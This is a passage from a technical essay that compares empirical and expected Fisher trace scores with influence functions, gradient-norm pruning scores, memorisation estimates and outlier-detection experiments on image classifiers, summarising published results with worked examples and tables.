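The leverage column also shows how much an image's predicted probability responds to its own label. If one label in the group of ten switches from class 0 to class 1, the fitted probability rises by 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.8. Geertsema and Geertsema prove for networks in general that the influence of a training image equals the response of the predictions to its label multiplied by the residual, summed over classes in the softmax case. If we apply their definition of this response to an image's own label and replace H with F, the total response of the image's predicted probabilities is exactly tr(F⁻¹F_i)/n.

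The weighted Fisher score therefore measures how closely a prediction would follow its label if the label changed. Influence also depends on how far the actual label is from the prediction. In the MNIST experiment, predicting the effect of changed labels from influence gave an R² of −0.20, partly because influence has the same value whichever class the label changes to. Geertsema and Geertsema don't count this as a flaw in influence, which measures the effect of an image's weight in the training loss.

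### What goes wrong in a deep network

F usually has no inverse. With K classes, each image contributes at most K − 1 independent directions, so 50,000 images in ten classes give F a rank of at most 450,000. In a network with a million parameters, that leaves at least 550,000 directions unconstrained. The standard remedy is damping, which replaces F with F + λI for some small positive λ.

The choice of λ can determine the ranking. If the directions the images contribute are all linearly independent, every image's leverage approaches K − 1 as λ approaches zero, so the images tie in the limit. If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of F, the inverse is close to I/λ and the score is approximately the plain trace divided by λn. The best argument for reading the plain trace as influence is that it is approximately proportional to the leverage under this very heavy damping.

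Removing an image can also be a large change. Suppose the two-feature example gains an image that is the only one to activate a third feature, at strength 1. Training puts a small quadratic penalty on the third weight, and the trained layer gives the image's label a probability of 0.99. Without the image, the weight returns to zero and the probability falls to 0.5, so the loss on the image rises by 0.68. The self-influence formula gives a rise of only 0.008, because it extrapolates from a probability of 0.99, where the gradient is nearly zero. The expected trace is also only 0.01, far below that of the other images.

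This is an extreme case of a memorised image, and both scores miss it because the network has fitted it so well. Here, computing the curvature from only the remaining data gives the correct change in the weight. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds some higher-order information about the removal to the usual formula, and reports accurate estimates for overparameterised models where ordinary influence functions perform poorly.

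Even in a convex model, an image can have little measured influence because its near-duplicates remain in the training set. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) describes a classifier with two neighbouring points of one class. Removing either point barely moves the decision boundary, but removing both changes it completely. In the two-feature example, each of the ten images has a leverage of only 0.1, yet removing all ten would leave θ₂ with no data. The plain trace does not account for duplicates, since it uses only the image and the finished network. Low influence scores for individual images are therefore weak evidence that the whole group can be safely deleted.

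### The tests against retraining

In early experiments, Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified MNIST digit and refitted a logistic regression without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. Koh and Liang also tested a small convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters and argued that influence functions remain useful when the loss is not convex.

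Basu, Pope and Feizi then tested many more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They measured the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual influence, which compares the two rankings and equals 1 if they agree completely. For a tiny network trained on the Iris flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The table gives their results for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with weight decay.

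| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These numbers cover only the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence. For the small network, the correlation fell considerably for images further down the ranking, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rank a whole dataset.

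For ImageNet, the correlations were very low, but the retraining was also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the images for two more passes, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, so the network had not converged. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

K and Søgaard tested how much randomness in training changes influence scores. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and compared the scores from pairs of runs that differed only in their starting parameters. The correlation was 0.02 for influence functions and 0.04 for leave-one-out retraining. The most influential tenth of the images overlapped by 26% and 19%, respectively, compared with 10% expected by chance. Changing the data order or the batch size gave correlations below 0.15.

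The task was very easy, with accuracies of 95–100%, so most of the true effects were probably tiny. Even so, these results undermine the idea that an image has one leave-one-out influence, measurable from a single network. The most stable of the other methods that K and Søgaard tested were the worst at finding deliberately poisoned data, so stability alone doesn't show that a method is good. They recommend averaging influence over several trained models.

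### A reply: a different target

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that such tests compare influence functions with the wrong target. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from continuing with the trained parameters.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the current parameters.
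- The network may not have converged, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula is linear and the true response is not.
- The software solves the matrix equation only approximately.

The first three dominated in all the networks that Bae and colleagues examined. This may depend on the network, since Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch and from the trained parameters gave similar results. Bae and colleagues consider the effect of longer training a nuisance that influence functions rightly leave out, and the ImageNet result supports this view.

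Their proposed target is the proximal Bregman response function. It asks how the parameters would change if training pushed up the loss on image i while keeping both the parameters and the predictions on the training set close to their current values. For softmax cross-entropy, the penalty on changed predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. A small parameter change d therefore minimises approximately

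½dᵀFd + (λ/2)|d|² − g_iᵀd / n

and setting the derivative to zero gives

d = (F + λI)⁻¹g_i / n

Here F comes directly from the divergence instead of standing in for the Hessian, and the derivation requires neither convergence nor an invertible F. The remaining errors, from linearisation and the approximate solver, were at least ten times smaller than the other gaps in most of the networks Bae and colleagues tested.

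Later work has largely accepted this. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss–Newton matrix for this reason, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates for groups of data against the proximal Bregman response instead of retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as exact for the new target. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still concludes that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice.

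The reply justifies the formula much better, but it changes the question. The damped estimate can show which images keep the current network's parameters near their present values, but not how a network trained from scratch without an image would behave, which is often what people want to know before they delete data.

*F-INE* (Panda et al., 2026) treats influence as a hypothesis test of whether the effect of removing data can be distinguished from the normal variation between runs. It estimates this within a single training run and uses the estimate to find poisoned data for a language model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2026) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling parameters near the trained ones, which also captures some higher-order effects.

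### Moving the parameters and changing other predictions

Removing an image can move the parameters a lot without changing the predictions much. In the two-feature example, removing a class 1 image from the group of ten moves the parameters 27 times as far as removing one from the group of ninety, and it changes each logit in its own group nine times as much. But the smaller group has ten images instead of ninety, so the total change in the logits over all 100 images is the same, about 1.43 by the linear estimate.

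*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) derives the distribution of leave-one-out effects on the parameters of linear models with about as many parameters as data points. In a two-class example, most points have low or moderate influence, and the number of points falls rapidly as influence increases further. Average influence is highest near the decision boundary, where the expected Fisher trace also tends to be high because the prediction is uncertain.

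However, that average combines two groups. At any given distance from the boundary, most points have low influence, while a smaller cluster, the points the model gets wrong, has high influence. Both the distance and the error refer to a model trained without the point. After training on the point, the model may classify it correctly and confidently, and the point's Fisher trace can then be low. Cui found a similar pattern in experiments that added artificial points, using final layers trained on MNIST and on chest X-rays. The theory covers only convex, linear models.

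The effect of image i on the loss of image j is at most the square root of the product of their self-influences, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a test image, self-influence is computed by applying the same formula to its own gradient. How close the effect comes to this limit depends on how well the two gradients are aligned.

*RelatIF* separates the two factors by dividing the influence of i on j by the square root of the self-influence of i. The top-ranked training image is then the one that affects j most for a fixed total change in the model's predictions. Another version divides by the length of the parameter change. When used to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, ordinary influence functions returned only 4,869 different images, to which the network gave a mean probability of 0.511. The normalised scores returned 26,430, with a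 mean probability of 0.928.

So a fairly small set of poorly fitted images dominates the unnormalised lists, which gives some support for treating high self-influence as a sign of broad effects. In a logistic regression on MNIST, retraining confirmed that removing the top images from the unnormalised lists changed the model about ten times as much as removing those RelatIF selected. Neither test used the plain trace.

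Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, arrive at nearly the same formula from the idea of similarity. Their Fisher kernel measures how alike two images are to the model:

κ(i, j) = g_iᵀF⁻¹g_j

This is n times the influence of i on j with F in place of H, so κ(i, i) is n times the self-influence. Khanna and colleagues use the kernel to choose a small set of training images that together represent a set of test images. They favour images close to the test set but penalise images close to each other, which avoids filling the chosen set with near-duplicates.

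A common shortcut, the "practical" Fisher kernel, replaces F with the identity. The diagonal of this kernel, g_iᵀg_i, is the empirical Fisher trace. Khanna and colleagues say that the shortcut recovers Koh and Liang's influence functions as a special case, although by the formulas above, the full kernel corresponds to them instead. In their experiments, dropping F had a significant effect on performance, and they kept the full matrix.

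## How the score relates to loss, gradient-norm and other per-image scores

Researchers who prune datasets or track the effect of training images use scores closely related to the empirical Fisher trace, such as its square root, one of its factors, or a weighted sum of its values over training. Experiments on those scores are therefore also evidence about the Fisher trace.

### GraNd and EL2N

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to find out early in training which images a network could do without. Their GraNd score is the length of the loss gradient for one image, averaged over several training runs:

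GraNd = E |g|, where g = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

For a single network, an image's gradient length is the square root of its empirical Fisher trace, so the two scores rank images identically. Averaging over several runs can make the rankings differ. If image A has gradient lengths of 1 and 7 in two runs and image B has 4.5 in both, B has the higher mean length (4.5 against 4), but A has the higher mean squared length (25 against 20.25). *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) squares the length before averaging, but Paul and colleagues do not.

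The argument for GraNd concerns a single training step. Image j contributes −ηg_j to the step, where η is the learning rate and g_j is the gradient of the loss on image j. Leaving the image out therefore changes the loss on another image, with gradient g_*, by about η g_*·g_j, which is at most η|g_*||g_j| in magnitude. An image with a short gradient must have a small effect on every other image in that step, but one with a long gradient may also have little effect on another image, because the two gradients may be at right angles. The bound does not cover the effect of retraining without the image.

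EL2N, the second score from the same paper, keeps only the prediction error:

EL2N = E |p − e_y|

The gradient of the loss for one image is g = Σ_k r_k j_k, where r = p − e_y is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, and j_k is the gradient of logit k. If the j_k are at right angles to each other and all have length c, then |g| = c|r|. If c is also the same for every image, GraNd, which is based on |g|, and EL2N, which is based on |r|, give the same ranking.

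For the final layer alone, the first two conditions hold exactly. The gradient of logit k with respect to W has h in row k and zeros elsewhere, so these gradients are orthogonal and all have length |h|. The third condition fails whenever feature vectors differ in length. Removing the feature norm |h| from the last-layer GraNd score gives EL2N.

EL2N also takes less computation than GraNd. *Coresets from Trajectories* points out that EL2N can be computed from predictions logged during training, while GraNd needs an extra forward and backward pass per image for every epoch (pass through the data) scored.

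### TracIn

TracIn, the method introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up effects over the course of training. A step on image i lowers the loss on image j by about η g_i·g_j, and the sum over all steps that used image i is its influence on j. In practice the method uses a few saved checkpoints in place of every step. When i and j are the same image, the result is

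TracIn self-influence = Σ_t η_t |g_i(t)|²

which is a sum of empirical Fisher traces, weighted by the learning rate at each checkpoint. Unlike the self-influence formula with an inverse Hessian, it doesn't estimate what would happen without the image. It estimates how much the steps on the image lowered the image's own loss along the way.

The approximation for individual steps is good. In a small MNIST network, the estimated changes in loss correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes. Checkpoints are a cruder substitute, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only some of them may reduce accuracy. In the MNIST network, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. An empirical trace from the finished network is equivalent to using only the last checkpoint.

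### Loss, entropy and the feature norm

The prediction error is nearly a function of the loss. If q = 1 − p_y is the probability that the network gives to all the wrong classes together, then

q · √(K/(K−1)) ≤ |p − e_y| ≤ q · √2

The lower limit applies when q is spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the upper limit when one wrong class has all of it. Since q = 1 − exp(−loss), ranking by prediction error is the same as ranking by loss when there are two classes. With ten classes the two limits differ by a factor of 1.34, so the rankings can order two images differently only if their q values are within that factor of each other.

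That covers many images at the top of the ranking, where q is close to 1. For example, if a ten-class network gives one image's label a probability of 0.2 and one wrong class 0.8, the loss is 1.61 and the prediction error is 1.13. If it gives another image's label 0.001 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, the loss is 6.91, over four times as high, but the prediction error is lower, at 1.05.

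Prediction entropy has a similar relationship to the expected score. The factor 1 − Σ_c p_c² and the entropy −Σ_c p_c log p_c are both zero for a fully confident prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. They give the same ranking for two classes but can disagree for three. For example, the probabilities (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) give a higher factor than (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), 0.519 compared with 0.465, but a lower entropy, 0.777 compared with 0.819.

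The feature norm can make a much larger difference:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| Recorded label | 1 | 1 |
| Squared length of h | 40 | 5 |
| Loss | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Prediction error (EL2N for one network) | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Empirical last-layer score | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Expected last-layer score | 13.6 | 2.9 |

Loss, EL2N and entropy rank B above A, but both last-layer scores reverse that order. They would also rank B first if the two feature vectors had equal length. A last-layer Fisher score therefore adds only the feature norm to the predicted probabilities and the label. Whether the norm is useful depends on what makes feature vectors long in a particular network, which can't be determined from the algebra.

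### The pruning experiments of 2021

To test their scores, Paul and colleagues trained ten networks, averaged each image's score over them, removed the images with the lowest scores and trained new networks on the rest for the same number of steps. They used ResNet18 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and CINIC-10, a larger ten-class set.

Removing half of CIFAR-10 using EL2N scores from a few epochs into training slightly improved test accuracy. Removing a quarter of CIFAR-100 this way reduced accuracy little or not at all. Scores from one architecture also worked for another, and VGG13 networks did as well on subsets chosen with ResNet18 scores as on subsets chosen with their own. Scores from a single network did worse than scores averaged over several, which is a concern for a Fisher ranking because it usually comes from one network.

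The highest-scoring images were not the most useful ones. When Paul and colleagues kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out about 500 images at the top of the ranking. When they kept half of the data, leaving those images out no longer helped.

They also tried three scores that do not use the recorded label, and none was better than choosing images at random. These results test the expected Fisher trace only indirectly. One score was the distance between p and the uniform distribution, whose square is Σ_c p_c² − 1/K. It is highest for confident predictions, so keeping the top half by this score keeps the images for which 1 − Σ_c p_c² is *lowest*. Another was the sum of the squared lengths of the logit gradients. For the final layer that would be K|h|², so this result is some evidence that gradient size without the prediction error is of little use for pruning.

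### The replication

More surprisingly, the first version of the paper reported that GraNd seemed to pick good subsets even at initialisation, before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that such scores mostly reflect the input norm, the magnitude of the vector of pixel values.

The suspicion is easy to justify for a single-layer network, where the pixels x replace h and the gradient length is |p − e_y||x|. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the prediction error |p − e_y| is about 0.95 for every image and the ranking depends only on |x|.

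Kirsch found a strong rank correlation between GraNd at initialisation and the input norm in three CIFAR-10 implementations. Neither did better than random selection in the pruning tests. The original result came from a bug in Flax, the library that Paul and colleagues had used. When they asked for the checkpoint at step 0, the loading function treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the scores "at initialisation" came from networks that had already been training. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

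The other results reproduced, including those for EL2N at epoch 20, and GraNd at that stage performed about as well. The failure is still relevant to Fisher scores in general, because whenever a network's prediction errors are nearly equal across images, the ranking depends almost entirely on the norms.

### Pruning comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons confirm the main CIFAR-10 result but also show how narrowly it applies. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after removing the lowest-scoring images. The CIFAR-10 numbers are from *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025), and the ImageNet numbers are from *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Training on all the images gave 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 73.1% on ImageNet.

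| Removed | CIFAR-10: random | EL2N | Entropy | ImageNet: random | EL2N | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.4 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| 50% | 93.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| 70% | 90.5 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.8 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 88.3 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 62.5 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| 90% | 83.7 | 38.7 | 82.6 | 52.3 | 12.9 | 39.0 |

On CIFAR-10, EL2N beats random selection until 70% to 80% of the images are removed, and then its performance drops sharply. On ImageNet, it is never better than random selection and is three points worse when 50% of the images are removed. Entropy, the closest score to the expected last-layer score in these tests, beats random selection by at most half a point and usually does worse.

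GraNd does even worse in *Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). On CIFAR-10 with its standard labels, its accuracy was 93.9%, 91.2% and 78.1% after removing 30%, 50% and 70% of the images, compared with 94.6%, 93.3% and 90.2% for random selection. With a fifth of the labels wrong and 70% of the images removed, GraNd reached 14.3% and random selection reached 85.3%.

The clean-label result at 50% is hard to reconcile with the 2021 experiments and with Kirsch's replication. Differences in the number of runs averaged, or in when the score is computed, might explain it. Cho and colleagues note that scores from a single moment in training, such as EL2N and entropy, vary considerably from run to run. All three comparisons also come from researchers proposing a competing method, who have less reason to tune GraNd or EL2N carefully. But both 2025 papers report that EL2N collapses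 under heavy pruning, and Paul and colleagues had seen this too.

They suspected that the highest-scoring images cover too little of the data. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (2026) supports this on ImageNet, using a separate pretrained network to measure how far each image lies from the centre of its class. When each method kept 5% of the images, the median image kept was at the 54th percentile of distance for random selection, the 66th for GraNd and the 78th for EL2N. For EL2N, 48% of the images kept were beyond the 80th percentile, which leaves too few ordinary examples for training.

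Part of the problem is therefore how people use the ranking. In Tan and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images kept, a method that divides images into bands by difficulty and samples from every band reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for random selection and 30.3% for EL2N.

Pruning is only weak evidence about influence. It shows that a network can do without many low-scoring images as a group, not that any one high-scoring image has a large effect. Paul and colleagues made a more direct comparison, with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation values for CIFAR-100, which measure how much training on an image changes the model's prediction for that image. They found no correlation between these values and their own scores. I would expect some agreement if the scores measured leave-one-out influence, so this is a serious problem for that interpretation.

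### Three quantities that are easy to confuse with the score

Some other per-image measures have similar names or formulas but use different derivatives.

| Quantity | What one differentiates | With respect to |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image Fisher matrix | Log-probability of each label | The network's parameters |
| Input Fisher information | Log-probability of each label | The image's pixels |
| Fisher information loss | Log-density of the released model | The training data |
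| Variance of gradients (VoG) | Logit of one class, at several checkpoints | The image's pixels |

Input Fisher information measures how much the prediction changes when the image changes slightly and the network stays fixed. The formula is the same as for F(x), but with pixel gradients in place of parameter gradients, and half the quadratic form again approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) uses this measure to split a medical scan into a component the prediction is sensitive to and a remainder.

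Computing the Fisher information with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters can change how images are ranked. In a two-class linear classifier where the difference between the logits is w·x, the gradient of that difference is x with respect to the weights and w with respect to the pixels. If p is the predicted probability of one class, the trace of the Fisher information is p(1−p)|x|² for the weights and p(1−p)|w|² for the pixels. Since |w| is the same for every image, the pixel version ranks images only by the classifier's uncertainty, while the parameter version also gives higher scores to images with a larger input norm.

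Fisher information loss reverses the roles of model and data. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, treat the released model as the observation and the training data as the unknown quantity that an attacker wants to estimate. For this to make sense, the model must be random given the data, so they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the trained parameters. The loss for one training example is then

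η = |J_f| / σ

where J_f holds the derivatives of the trained parameters with respect to that example's values, |J_f| is its largest singular value, and η no longer means the learning rate. No unbiased estimate of any of those values can have a standard deviation below 1/η. If η is 0.5, for instance, the typical error is at least 2, even for an attacker who knows all the other training data.

This quantity is closer to influence than the Fisher trace is, because it measures how the trained parameters respond to a training example. Like influence functions, J_f contains the inverse Hessian. However, the quantity measures the response to a small change in the example, and Hannun and colleagues derive it for convex linear models such as logistic regression.

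VoG, from Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker's *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, measures how much the gradient of one logit with respect to an image's pixels varies across several checkpoints. It is not based on Fisher information. To compute it, they take the standard deviation of each pixel's gradient across the checkpoints (not the variance, despite the name), average over the pixels and normalise within each class. The logit can be that of the recorded class or the predicted one, so VoG does not need a label.

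An image has a VoG of zero before normalisation if its pixel gradients stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, even if they are large. The choice of checkpoints can also reverse how the score relates to error. In the first three epochs, images with a high VoG had lower error rates than the others, but in the last three they had higher ones.

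## Do high scores find atypical images?

To test whether a Fisher score finds atypical images, we need another way to identify them. Researchers have mostly inspected the top-ranked images, planted outliers, or estimated memorisation by retraining many networks.

### Checking atypicality without the score

Looking at the images is the most direct check, because atypicality is defined only by the picture and its class. But it can easily mislead, since someone who knows that a photograph came from the top of a ranking can usually find something odd about it, and a few images from each end reveal little about the order in between. Networks may also differ from people in what they treat as typical, as *Laplace Sample Information* warns about its own ranking.

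Planting outliers, such as two digits drawn on top of each other, removes the need to judge which images are atypical and makes it possible to compute an AUROC. However, a score that finds planted outliers may still miss naturally occurring ones.

Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimates need neither. They come from comparing networks trained with and without each image. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, every one on a random 70% of the images. By their error bound, the typical error is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.05 with 2,000.

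Images with estimates near 0 looked clearly typical, and those with estimates near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet images have an estimate of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

Many memorised images are therefore useful. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that raised the accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with just one training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike, which would explain why the training image helped. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45% and hardly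 changed it on the rest.

Memorisation estimates are an imperfect measure of atypicality because they don't separate atypical images from mislabelled ones, and they miss strange images whose labels the network would have predicted without training on them. They are still the best large-scale check available, so it is worrying that Paul and colleagues found no correlation between them and GraNd or EL2N, two close relatives of the empirical Fisher trace.

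### Unusual inputs shown after training

Martin and Elster tested their Fisher form on several kinds of unusual input. The Fisher form measures how sensitive a prediction is to changes along one chosen direction in parameter space. They compared it with the entropy of the softmax output and with two methods that need more computation, a deep ensemble and dropout. The ensemble averages the entropies of five independently trained networks. Dropout averages the entropies of repeated predictions from one network, with random parts of it switched off each time.

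The first network classified photographs of streets, buildings, forests, mountains, glaciers and the sea, with a test accuracy of about 80%. Inverting the green colour channel lowered accuracy to 30%. The table gives the AUROC for telling the unusual inputs from the ordinary ones.

| Unusual inputs | Fisher form | Deep ensemble | Dropout | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with inverted green channel | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
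| Card payments from a range left out of training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Dogs on dark backgrounds, left out of training | well above 0.5 for much of training | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

So the Fisher form matched an ensemble while using one network instead of five. An AUROC of 0.76 is still modest, since the score puts about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

Martin and Elster also compared the measures on single images by converting each value to the percentage of test images with a lower one. The sea photograph with the inverted green channel scored higher on the Fisher form than 98.2% of the test images. Adding noise to the same photograph made the network classify it as "forest", and the softmax output implied an error probability of only 2.1%. This version scored higher on the Fisher form than 97.2% of the test images, so the Fisher form indicated a problem that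 the softmax output did not.

The other two tests in the table used incomplete training data. For the card payments, Martin and Elster divided the data at a threshold on its main component and trained a fraud detector on one side only. The detector reached 95% accuracy on held-out payments from that side and 79% on those from the other side.

The dog experiment is closer to what can go wrong with image data. Martin and Elster compressed dog photographs into short lists of numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from such a list. They picked the number that varied most between photographs, which seemed to track background brightness. They trained a classifier on cats and only the half of the dogs with brighter backgrounds. Its accuracy was about 80% on held-out images similar to its training images, but 1% on dogs with dark backgrounds, nearly all of which it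 classified as cats.

These dogs scored as *less* suspicious than the ordinary images on all three entropy measures. They scored as more suspicious on the Fisher form for much of training, but its AUROC also began to fall after about 15 epochs. By epoch 20, the network's highest class probability on the left-out dogs averaged about 99%. Martin and Elster therefore used the network from epoch 8 for their image-by-image analysis. Someone who did not already know which dogs were unusual would have had no obvious reason to stop at epoch 8, because accuracy was only starting to level off when detection got worse.

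In the earlier paper, from 2019, Martin and Elster also tested the expected Fisher trace. Their unusual inputs were adversarial examples, handwritten digits with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the network, which lowered its accuracy from 98.5% to 52.5%. The trace had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the quadratic form and 0.93 for its normalised version. This is a good result for the trace, but a person would still recognise most of these digits as ordinary. Such changes push an image towards a decision boundary, where predictions are uncertain and the trace tends to be high, so the test may mostly have measured closeness to the boundary.

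### Why the result does not carry over to training images

None of the unusual inputs in these tests were in the training set. Martin and Elster's argument for the Fisher form depends on this, because it concerns inputs unlike the data that determined the parameters, which includes every training image. If the green-inverted sea image had been in the training set, training would have pushed the network's probability of "sea" for that image towards 1, and the image's score would probably have dropped.

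The result applies to training images only if the network fits atypical images later or less completely than typical ones. This is plausible early in training. It is much less plausible once training accuracy is nearly 100%, although small differences in confidence could remain.

A safer approach is to score each image with a network that was not trained on it. One could divide the dataset into five parts, train five networks that each leave out a different part, and use each network to score the part it left out. Converting the scores to percentages within each part, as Martin and Elster do, would make them comparable across networks. This approach takes five training runs instead of one.

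Feldman and Zhang point out that networks normally fit the images they train on, so an image's memorisation estimate usually equals one minus the accuracy of the networks that did not train on it. The rate at which those networks misclassify the image therefore approximates memorisation without any gradients. A held-out Fisher score would have to do better than this error rate to be worth computing.

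### Outliers inside the training set

Shu and Zhu scored training images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 using two standard networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They looked at the five highest-scoring images for each network and dataset, and judged most of these 20 images difficult even for people, especially the MNIST digits. They concluded that their measure is good at detecting outliers.

Unlike a Fisher trace, the measure in this test concerned changes to the pixels. As derived earlier, it reduces to exp(loss) − 1 whenever the perturbed quantities can move all the logits independently. If that holds here, sorting by loss would have found the same difficult images, and the scores above 10 that DenseNet121 gave to a few CIFAR-10 images mean that it assigned their recorded labels a probability below 1/11. Its training accuracy was 99.87%, so it got only about 60 of its 45,000 training images wrong.

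To test their measure against known answers, Shu and Zhu made composite images by overlapping two MNIST digits of different classes, shifted by up to four pixels. They randomly gave each composite the label of one of its two digits, added 2,700 composites to the 54,000 original training images and trained for 50 more epochs. They then compared their measure with the Jacobian norm, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels.

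The two ROC curves, which determine the AUROC, were almost identical. Shu and Zhu's measure did much better on the precision–recall curve, which shows what share of the images above each cut-off are real outliers. That share matters here because outliers made up 4.8% of the data.

The Jacobian norm is the pixel counterpart of the square root of the empirical Fisher trace. So if Shu and Zhu's measure ranks images by loss, the comparison shows only that loss beat a gradient norm at the top of the ranking, which is little reason to use the trace. The random labels also help any score based on loss, because the network can't tell from a picture of a 3 on top of an 8 which label it received and can only memorise the answer. A composite with a predictable label would look just as strange but might have a much lower loss.

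For natural images on a larger scale, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, ranked ImageNet by self-influence with a ResNet50. They showed random samples from three parts of the ranking, which is better than showing only the extremes:

- In the top tenth, the images were either mislabelled or ambiguous, with cluttered backgrounds that contained more than the labelled object.
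- Around the middle, some had several copies of the object or a busy background.
- In the bottom tenth, the labelled object was usually prominent and filled most of the picture.

This is the clearest evidence that a gradient-based ranking of ordinary training images follows something like typicality. How much of it applies to a Fisher trace depends on how Schioppa and colleagues computed self-influence. The full formula needs the inverse Hessian, which is out of reach for 25 million parameters. They used Arnoldi iteration, a standard method for finding the largest eigenvalues of a matrix, kept the ten directions with the strongest curvature and ignored all the others:

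self-influence ∝ Σ_k (g · e_k)² / λ_k

Here g is the loss gradient for the image, e_k is one of the ten directions and λ_k is its curvature. This would be the empirical Fisher trace if it included all the directions and did not divide by λ_k.

Schioppa and colleagues have a good reason to drop the weakly curved directions, since errors in the estimated Hessian have the largest effect there. But the rest of the data also constrain these directions least, so a rare image could have a large effect on them. Without them, the ranking may be closer to a ranking by gradient size than the name "self-influence" suggests.

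Retraining experiments give another reason for caution. Schioppa and colleagues found that removing ImageNet images with low self-influence before retraining reduced accuracy more than removing the same number with high self-influence. Feldman and Zhang found that removing memorised ImageNet images reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. These results would be hard to reconcile if the images with high self-influence were also the memorised ones.

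### How much information one image adds

Two further measures start from what the network would lose without the image. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, compare the network's outputs f(x) with those of a network trained without image i:

unique information = (1/2σ²) · average over x of |f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)|²

The average runs over images outside the training set. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outputs after adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to both. (Without the noise, the divergence between two different deterministic outputs would be infinite.) For a small change in the parameters, it becomes

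(1/2σ²) (θ − θ₋ᵢ)ᵀ F (θ − θ₋ᵢ)

where F is the average Fisher matrix for outputs with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The matrix describes how sensitive the predictions for *other* images are, and image i enters through the parameter change it causes. A Fisher trace contains no such change.

The measure is closely related to self-influence, though. If we insert the influence-function estimate H⁻¹g_i/n for the parameter change and assume that H = F, the result is

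g_iᵀF⁻¹g_i / (2σ²n²)

which is the self-influence divided by 2σ²n. The assumption holds for a linear model with squared loss and no weight penalty, if the new images resemble the training images.

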